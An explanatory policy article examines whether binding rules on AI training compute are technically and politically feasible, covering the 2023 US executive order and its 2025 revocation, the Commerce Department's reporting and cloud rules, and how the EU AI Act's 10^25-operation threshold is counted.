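# Technical and political feasibility of binding rules on AI training compute and reporting

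## What technical and political feasibility mean for a rule on AI training

Rules on AI training compute are laws, executive orders and proposed treaties that tie legal duties to the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. President Biden issued the first in October 2023, Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the federal government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25, and US states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own laws. More ambitious proposals would require AI chips to report their location or cap the size of training runs by treaty.

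A rule on AI training is technically infeasible if nobody can measure or check what it requires, and politically infeasible if nobody with the power to pass, keep and enforce it will do so. The two problems need different remedies. Engineers can build better measurement tools, but these may not persuade a legislator who dislikes the rule for other reasons.

### Counting the operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters, which takes arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total over the whole process is the model's training compute. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to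 the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

For language models there is a handy approximation:

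C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 reflects the work per parameter per token: about two operations to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

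This model is well above the EU threshold and at a little over a third of the US state threshold. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Since the developer chooses N and D, it knows roughly where the model will fall relative to these thresholds before it spends anything on the run.

The formula is less precise in some cases. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and N should then be the part in use. There is also no agreed standard for which compute to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, while the EU also counts later refinement. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact method was not critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far above a threshold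 but wrong for one just below it. At that growth rate, the tenfold gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds is about 20 months of growth.

Legislators want to regulate models that could do large-scale harm, but harm is hard to measure beforehand, so a law can measure the number of training operations, or compute, instead. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training objective, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, and would base the required precautions on the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

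A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out salaries and failed experiments, so the actual costs are higher.

### What makes compute governable

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build the case for governing compute on four properties that follow from this or go along with it:

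- Compute is detectable. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in one place, and those chips draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A seller or a government can keep a chip from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. People can count chips, their speeds and their hours of use.
- Its supply is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the making of the machines that fabricate them, so a government has few firms to deal with.

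In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say that compute governance matters because it is feasible. They also point out that several of the co-authors work at OpenAI, which such rules would cover, and call suspicion about this healthy.

The properties show what a government could do with compute, but not that any government has done it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on figures the developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find a training run that a developer had not disclosed. Compute is therefore quantifiable in the same way as income, which a tax office can assess if it has the necessary records, powers and staff.

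Detectability is the property most open to dispute, since a developer might spread one training run over many sites. Ansari reports that startups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and he thinks frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade if such methods keep improving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to work, so governments can concentrate on data centres. The two positions are compatible for now, because a model with 10 billion parameters is a fortieth the size of the one in the worked example, and spreading a run over a dozen data centres is very different from spreading it over a million laptops.

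A compute rule would also, by design, miss dangerous models that take little compute to train. Heim and colleagues use AlphaFold 2 to show how much a specialised model can do on little compute. It predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, and training it took fewer than 10^23 operations. A threshold low enough to cover a harmful model trained with so little compute would also cover a great many harmless ones.

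### Two kinds of feasibility

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, called a proposal feasible if it satisfies all the constraints that bear on it, so one unmet constraint is enough to make it infeasible. He complained that people who call a policy politically infeasible often can't name the constraint, as someone who calls a project technically infeasible usually can, or only mean that the policy would do someone serious political damage. He wanted analysts to state every such judgement as specific constraints, and he sorted the political ones into three groups: limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and the institutional framework. A compute bill can run into any of them. Its sponsor may lack the votes, its costs may fall on a few companies with money for lobbyists, or a governor may hold a veto.

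The American political scientist John Kingdon studied which ideas survive long enough for lawmakers to consider them seriously. According to a teaching handout from Cochrane, the health-research network, his criteria are that an idea must be technically feasible, fit dominant values and the national mood, and look acceptable given future constraints, such as the budget and the likely supporters and opponents. The technical requirement is not demanding. A review cited in Hudson's *Technical Feasibility*, a glossary entry on Kingdon's framework, requires only that creating or implementing the proposal be "at least a possibility". Hudson adds that the resources need not exist yet if people could easily create them. For a rule on training, then, technical feasibility means that someone can measure, comply with and check what the rule requires, using tools that exist or that engineers could build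 in time.

Governments can seriously consider a policy without ever adopting it, and Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats why this happens as a separate puzzle. In 2024, for example, California's legislature approved Senate Bill 1047, including its compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, propose a yes-or-no test of feasibility and a comparative one. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* formalizes both tests. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if somebody has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0, meaning that A gives O some chance of happening. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | best A), the probability of O given the best action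 open to anyone. Hard constraints include contradictions, laws of nature and, for a while, the absolute limits of a budget or workforce. Soft constraints include the economic system, political institutions, culture and other people's motivation.

The qualification "other people" matters because, on this account, a person's own reluctance never makes an action infeasible for her. She could do it if she chose. A governor who dislikes a compute bill can still sign it, but for someone campaigning for the bill, the governor's dislike is a soft constraint, and perhaps a severe one. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, makes the same point with an example from American healthcare. A senator who wants reform only has to vote for it, while volunteers have to change many minds with very little time and money. Any claim about feasibility therefore needs to specify for whom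 the action is feasible and by when.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that this account, by assuming people try, overlooks whatever stops them from trying. That is a serious gap for legislation, where many bills fail because no legislator wants to introduce them. A definition that suits compute rules has to account for unwillingness to act. Political feasibility is then the likelihood that those with the power to enact, keep and enforce a rule will do so, given their interests and institutions.

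Both technical and political limits can be hard or soft, depending partly on how soon a law takes effect. No one has a working prototype of an AI chip that counts its own operations in a way its owner can't tamper with; Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, then four more years for it to spread widely. This is as hard a limit as any for a law that takes effect next January, but it may be no limit at all for one that takes effect in 2036. Political limits can also be hard over a short period. The philosopher David Wiens has argued that money, institutions and motivation can each be stretched only so far, so "soft" constraints have hard limits too. Silva replies that this only shows some of these constraints to be hard, and leaves the rest as soft as before. Wiens's point matters more for a law with a fixed date, because a sponsor who is ten votes short in the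 last week of a session has almost no time to find them.

### How to assess each kind

Technical feasibility comes down to four questions, and a rule can do well on one and badly on the next.

Training compute can be measured, though people disagree over what to include in the count. Whether developers can comply depends on what the rule requires. They could easily report a number they have already worked out for their own budgets, but they could not use chips with a built-in meter today, since nobody sells them.

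The main difficulty is checking compliance from outside. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already keep billing records of chip types and chip-hours, and Ansari considers these records usable now. He also reports that software classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy among cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise what they are doing. A customer might also split a training run into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which the same run could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Cloud companies would each see only small customers unless they compared records.

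A rule with a fixed compute threshold may not still cover its target in five years. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the models the rule was meant to cover gradually fall below the threshold.

Ansari grades the tools on a four-step scale adapted from engineers' readiness scales: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Most of the tools a treaty would depend on fall into the last two categories. He rates each tool by its most advanced publicly documented state and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree.

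There is nothing as orderly for judging political feasibility. Some of the evidence is public, including committee votes, vetoes, lobbying disclosures and, above all, whether a rule outlives the government that made it. Executive Order 14110 did not, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Opinion polls are weaker evidence than they look. An estimate quoted in the discussion of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, an online essay, puts support for regulating AI at 70%, with 21% against, but people who favour regulation in general may not support a particular threshold or vote on it.

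Before a rule has been voted on, any assessment of its political feasibility has to be a forecast. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, proposed giving each policy option its own probability, based on the main actors' capacities and intentions, the pressure of public opinion, how the actors interact and the rules they operate under. To estimate these probabilities, he turned to the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The method makes experts commit to a probability and a time period, but the whole panel can still be wrong, particularly about a technology with few precedents.

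Administrative capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and legal powers an authority has for running a rule, falls between technical and political feasibility. If an agency employs nobody who can tell whether reports of training runs are plausible, the limit is technical when there are no such experts to hire, and political when the legislature won't pay their salaries. Ansari takes the 2023 order to show that reporting on compute is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies had reason to mislead. An agency's workload can also grow without any change to the rule, because more developers exceed any fixed compute threshold as chips get cheaper.

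### Finding the constraint that decided the outcome

Most rules face several obstacles at once, and listing them doesn't explain the outcome. The deciding constraint is the one whose removal would have changed the outcome with everything else left the same. When a bill dies by veto, the veto was the deciding constraint if the same bill would have become law under a governor willing to sign it. If the original governor would have vetoed the bill even with a perfect method of verification, poor verification was not the deciding constraint.

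"The outcome" also needs to be specific. Passing a rule, keeping it, enforcing it and covering the right models are different outcomes, and a rule may pass for one reason and later fail for another.

It is harder to say which limit stopped a rule when either one would have been enough. Suppose a bill requires tamper-proof meters on every AI chip, but the meters don't exist and the legislature has no majority for the bill. Removing one limit would still leave the other in the way, so on a strict reading neither was decisive, and it is more accurate to name both. The political limit nearly always acts first, since a bill reaches a committee long before it reaches an engineer. That order is a poor guide to which limit mattered, because a bill's death in committee doesn't show whether it would have worked.

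The other problem is the phrase "leave everything else as it was", because technology and politics affect each other. A cheap and discreet way to verify compute can win votes from legislators who worry about trade secrets. A high threshold exempts small firms, which then have less reason to fight the bill. Politics can also change what is technically possible, since a government that badly wants verification can pay for the research. But better technology does not always make a rule easier to pass. Ansari finds that the tools with the strongest powers of verification and enforcement also draw the most severe political objections, over privacy and national sovereignty, and he doubts that engineering alone can resolve them. For example, a chip that its maker's government can switch off from abroad would be excellent for enforcement, but it would be very hard to persuade the country that has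 to import it to accept it.

Technical and political reasons for opposing a bill can't be cleanly separated after the fact, but the bill's history often helps. Opponents usually give reasons, and sponsors often amend a bill to meet them. If the sponsors fixed a technical defect and the opponents then dropped their objection, the defect was a real reason for their opposition. If the opponents soon raised a different objection, it probably wasn't. Where the sponsors never attempted a fix, any judgement about the defect's importance is a guess about how people would have behaved, and deserves less confidence than a vote count.

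### Does calling a rule infeasible make it so?

Political forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. If enough supporters of a rule conclude that it can't pass, they stop asking for it, legislators hear from nobody who wants it, and it doesn't pass. The philosopher Juha Räikkä, whom Lawford-Smith quotes, noted an old tendency to dismiss new suggestions by calling them "impossible" or "utopian".

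In an essay on moratoriums, Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to AI development, describe investors, politicians and AI safety researchers who would welcome one but publicly argue for something smaller because they consider a halt infeasible. They say too many of the people they spoke to reasoned this way. If they are right, support for a halt looks smaller than it is, and each person who keeps quiet gives others a reason to do the same. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, a campaign group, the experts around her told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. Three years later, she sees the idea moving quickly through the Overton window, the range of positions considered respectable in public debate. Her evidence is about what people are willing to discuss, which is still some way from a vote on a pause.

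*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* points out that China has passed binding rules on deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, although Americans often hear that competition with China makes such laws impossible, and that rival powers reached agreements on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. These examples refute the general claim that rivals never regulate, but they are weaker support for a cap on training compute, because a labelling rule restricts a country's developers far less than a limit on the size of their models would.

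The reply is that campaigns have limited time, money and goodwill. A group that spends two years on a bill with no path to a majority can't spend them on a reporting law that might have passed, and its opponents can quote its boldest demand against its modest ones. The essay on pausing AI as bad politics draws a comparison with housing. A reader there objected that housing has no great geopolitical stakes and that builders are much weaker than AI companies. The reader added that more radical messages may be needed when the odds are long. Neither side offers much beyond analogy. Some who make the diagnosis also have a stake in it. For example, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for more effort to persuade policymakers, and its author, who runs a think tank that does that work, tells readers to discount the claim accordingly.

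Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as a matter of degree. An outcome with a low probability can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, and only an outcome with no chance at all is never worth the effort. An estimate of that probability should also specify who would act and by when. "Congress is unlikely to pass a cap on training compute before 2029" is more useful than "A cap is politically impossible" because people can check the forecast against what happens, and a campaigner can ask which members would have to change their minds.

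## The US federal reporting order of 2023 and its end in 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the largest models and from anyone who owned or was acquiring a very large computing cluster. The rules on compute were a small part of the order, which also covered civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

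### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, which AlphaFold 2 would not have reached.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the federal government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against physical and cyber attack
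- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and any safety measures taken in response.

The order directed NIST, the government's standards agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: helping people outside governments obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

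Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second across machines in one data centre linked by a fast network, equivalent to about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. All these thresholds were provisional, and Biden told the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them up to date.

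### How the two thresholds fit together

The model threshold is a total and the cluster threshold is a speed, so time connects the two. If a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s runs at 40% of its peak, which is a reasonable assumption for a large training run, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

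The order covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. Officials could use a cluster's size to calculate the largest run it could have completed since it opened, which gave them a rough check on developers. If a company had owned such a cluster for a year and reported no large run, officials would have had reason to ask how it was using the chips.

The check missed some clusters that could train a reportable model. A cluster with half the threshold speed would need 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, which is still a practical length for a training run, and its owner did not have to report it. The gap was much wider for biological models. A cluster with a thousandth of the threshold speed, or about 320 A100s, could reach 10^23 operations in 29 days, so the government relied almost entirely on developers to report those models.

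### A survey under a law from the Korean War

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The president may obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the Act, including for studies of the country's industrial capabilities. Earlier presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security already used it to survey other industries.

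The Bureau sent AI companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Eight months later, in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), it wrote that it had collected the information the order called for, and it referred to "companies that completed the survey". Some companies therefore reported, but the Bureau did not name them or say how many there were. Most of what they reported about models above the threshold must have concerned plans or training in progress, because the Bureau assessed that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

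The survey went only to companies that officials had identified as developing such models or planning to, so a developer they had overlooked would not have received it.

### The quarterly reporting rule

Under the rule that the Bureau proposed on 11 September 2024, any company that had passed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The Bureau would then have sent questions on the topics in Biden's order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

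The Bureau also tightened some definitions. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. It measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds chip makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. To be covered, a cluster now needed a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100, but its machines no longer had to share a single data centre. "Training" included later refinement as well as pre-training, but the Bureau did not specify whether developers should add the two together, which a company just below 10^26 operations would have needed to know. The Bureau left biological models for a separate survey.

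The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. In a separate rule for cloud providers, the Bureau put the cost of a lawyer at $157 an hour, including benefits and overheads. Even if lawyers did all the work at that rate, the total would be about $785,000 a year, a little over 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a single final training run at 10^26. The Bureau may have underestimated the hours, but cost would become a serious obstacle only if the estimate were too low by a very large factor.

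### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

A foreign developer could avoid the reporting duty by renting American chips. Biden therefore also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers, this time under the president's emergency economic powers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and require their foreign resellers to do the same.

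Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer's training run that could produce a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. This reporting duty would have applied if a provider knew about such a run, was aware of a high probability of one, or wilfully ignored the signs. Violators could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

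This rule would have affected far more businesses than the reporting rule. The Bureau estimated that it would affect between 25 cloud providers and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which the Bureau thought would not be affected. It expected each firm to spend 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, designing an identity-checking programme, not counting the yearly cost of running it.

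President Trump had already ordered the rule's identity checks on foreign cloud customers in Executive Order 13984. He issued that order in the final days of his first term, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Biden added the requirement to report AI training.

### The objections and the replies

One objection to the reporting rule is that it stretched the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and requiring companies to report the results of self-replication tests looks more like product-safety regulation. The Bureau replied in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether they were safe enough for defence work.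 That is a good argument for asking how many companies are developing such models and how secure they are, but a weaker one for requiring results from tests of what a terrorist could do with a model. The Bureau justified those tests less directly, arguing that the government had to prepare the defence industry for hostile uses and might need to invest in countermeasures. However, the Act's wording on information is very broad, and the Bureau was only asking for reports; its proposal would not have let it stop a training run. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed the reporting rule.

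Companies could also worry about trade secrets, since the reports would describe unreleased models and how their owners guarded them. The Act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This prohibition does not protect the information from theft, and a collection of every leading developer's security arrangements would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

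The burden was a more serious objection to the cloud rule. When the Commerce Department first asked about identity checks in 2021, most respondents expected substantial costs. Some warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries if the government could restrict their accounts. The Bureau responded by letting providers design their own programmes, offering exemptions to those with good security practices and dropping the idea of verifying national identification numbers. Other respondents doubted that the checks would work at all because competent hackers would get around them, a problem that flexible programmes do not solve.

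When the Bureau described its survey of AI companies, it mentioned no complaints that reporting was technically hard. It asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the data and where the thresholds should be, but not on whether developers could count their operations. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a response from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, but that does not make it harder to count.

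The cloud rule posed a harder technical problem, because a provider can see how many chips a customer rents without knowing what the customer does with them. The Bureau asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model above the threshold. It evidently had no settled list, and any list would have been less useful against a customer who split a run among several providers.

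### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the revocation on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Neither objection was about whether training operations can be counted. The second seems aimed at other parts of the order, such as those on equity and civil rights, but the reporting duty ended with them.

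Both of the Bureau's rules were unfinished when the order was revoked. Comments on the quarterly reporting rule had closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months earlier. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The revocation then removed the order that the rule was meant to carry out. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only compulsory reporting on models known to have been completed by companies under the order.

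The cloud rule kept part of its legal basis because Trump left his own 2021 order in place. He could have dropped the rule's reporting requirement for AI training and finalized its identity checks, but the rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, two months into his term, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without anyone's consent. A final regulation usually lasts longer, because an agency that wants to repeal it has to publish a new proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. But finishing the reporting rule in late 2024 would have offered little protection. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel regulations finalized in the last months of the previous one by simple majorities, with the president's signature. That period began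 in August 2024, and Republicans controlled both houses from January 2025. To avoid this risk, the Bureau would have had to finish the rule within about nine months of Biden's order, but it took more than ten months to propose it.

### What decided the outcome

Even a perfect, tamper-proof meter in every AI chip would not have changed Trump's reasons for revoking the order in January 2025 or his power to do so. Inaccurate reports might have become a serious problem later, but the order ended before they could.

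The 2023 order probably ended because the government changed. If Vice President Harris had won the election, she would very probably have kept an order from the administration she served in, and the Bureau could have finished its reporting rule in 2025.

The order's legal form probably also contributed to the end of the reporting duty. If Congress had put the same duty in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. The Republicans' 53 senators were seven short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, so the duty would probably have stayed in law. His officials might still have declined to enforce it, so a statute would have been more likely to preserve the duty than to keep the reports coming. The choice of an executive order was also largely political, since Congress had passed no such statute.

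In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, some of its tasks are similar to those in Biden's order, and it aims to widen national-security oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis, without licensing. By then state legislators had put the 10^26 threshold into laws, which a president can't revoke by executive order.

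## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it together, so no single officeholder can revoke it as Trump revoked Biden's order. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. One chapter covers general-purpose models and applies to developers anywhere who put such a model on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

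### From an operation count to legal duties

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model roughly qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in its draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. It raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

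Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is hard to establish directly. Under *Article 51*, a model is therefore presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

*Article 52*, on the same European Commission website, then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), developers are expected to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, since they must reserve chips in advance. The Commission therefore wants an estimate before pre-training begins. A developer whose estimate is below the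 threshold must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops or sells the model.

When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as managing a risk that still exists. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will take into account how far the model exceeds 10^25, and the standard of "most advanced" rises as models improve. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 in late 2026 would therefore have a much better case than one with the same total in 2023, when very few models had used so much compute.

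The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This power makes the threshold less rigid, but it would not cover a specialised model like AlphaFold 2. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It would do so by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states block it. The Commission's website still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026.

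Developers of models in the stricter class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. Developers who release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are normally exempt from most of the documentation duties, but not if the model is in the stricter class.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not define an adequate evaluation or a sufficient reduction in risk. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in these details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to the stricter class, a developer writes a framework for managing risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The developer must assess at least four dangers: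 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep to it, and may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. Developers who don't sign have to show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

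According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must count the compute used for pre-training and later refinement, along with any other compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The American reporting proposal left this point open.

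They must also count the compute spent generating synthetic data, meaning training material that another model or an earlier version of the same one has written, unless the data is publicly available. That includes material they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the work of generating all 100. This can be a substantial amount. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, and its developer keeps a tenth of them to train a model of the same size:

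- generating the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23
- training on the part it keeps: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^23

The generation takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during later training. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This last exclusion is generous because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability while its own total stays below 10^25, and the Commission would then have to designate it individually.

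The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the operations in each pass, which for many language models reduces to the 6ND formula. The hardware-based method uses the chips instead:

C = N × L × H × U

N is now the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed, and U the share of that peak they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with a billion parameters for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half that speed, the training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

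Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that trains with less precise numbers to save time therefore gets no discount.

### A model close to the threshold

Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Suppose a developer spends 0.9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 0.2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and private synthetic data:

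0.9 × 10^25 + 0.2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^25

The model is over the threshold, although pre-training alone would have left it under. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it should notify the Commission before pre-training begins. If it decided on the extra training later, it has two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission.

The purpose of the later compute also matters. If three-quarters of the 0.2 × 10^25 operations had been used for red-team tests, which don't count toward the threshold, the total would be 0.95 × 10^25 and no notification would be required.

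With the permitted error, a reported figure of 1.1 × 10^25 is consistent with a true total anywhere in this range:

1.1 × 10^25 × (1 ± 0.3) = 0.77 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^25

The developer can't be sure that it crossed the threshold, but its best estimate is above, so it should notify.

The error can also work the other way. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, an honest team could estimate 0.85 × 10^25 and therefore not notify, even though the true total is within 30% of its estimate. The hardware-based method can easily produce such differences. A team that believes its chips achieved 40% of their peak speed might calculate 0.9 × 10^25 for pre-training, while one that assumes 50% would get 1.1 × 10^25 for the same run.

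Honest estimates can therefore fall on either side of the threshold when the true total is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. A developer may not simply subtract 30% from its best estimate, because the margin is meant for uncertainty and the developer has to document its assumptions. But an outsider would find it hard to tell a convenient assumption from an honest one. The Commission also asks for the total to two significant figures, though the second figure is not very informative when the error is 30%.

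Developers' rapid scaling limits the damage. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a little over five months, so its next model would probably be clearly above the threshold.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model somebody else has trained takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was in the stricter class, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

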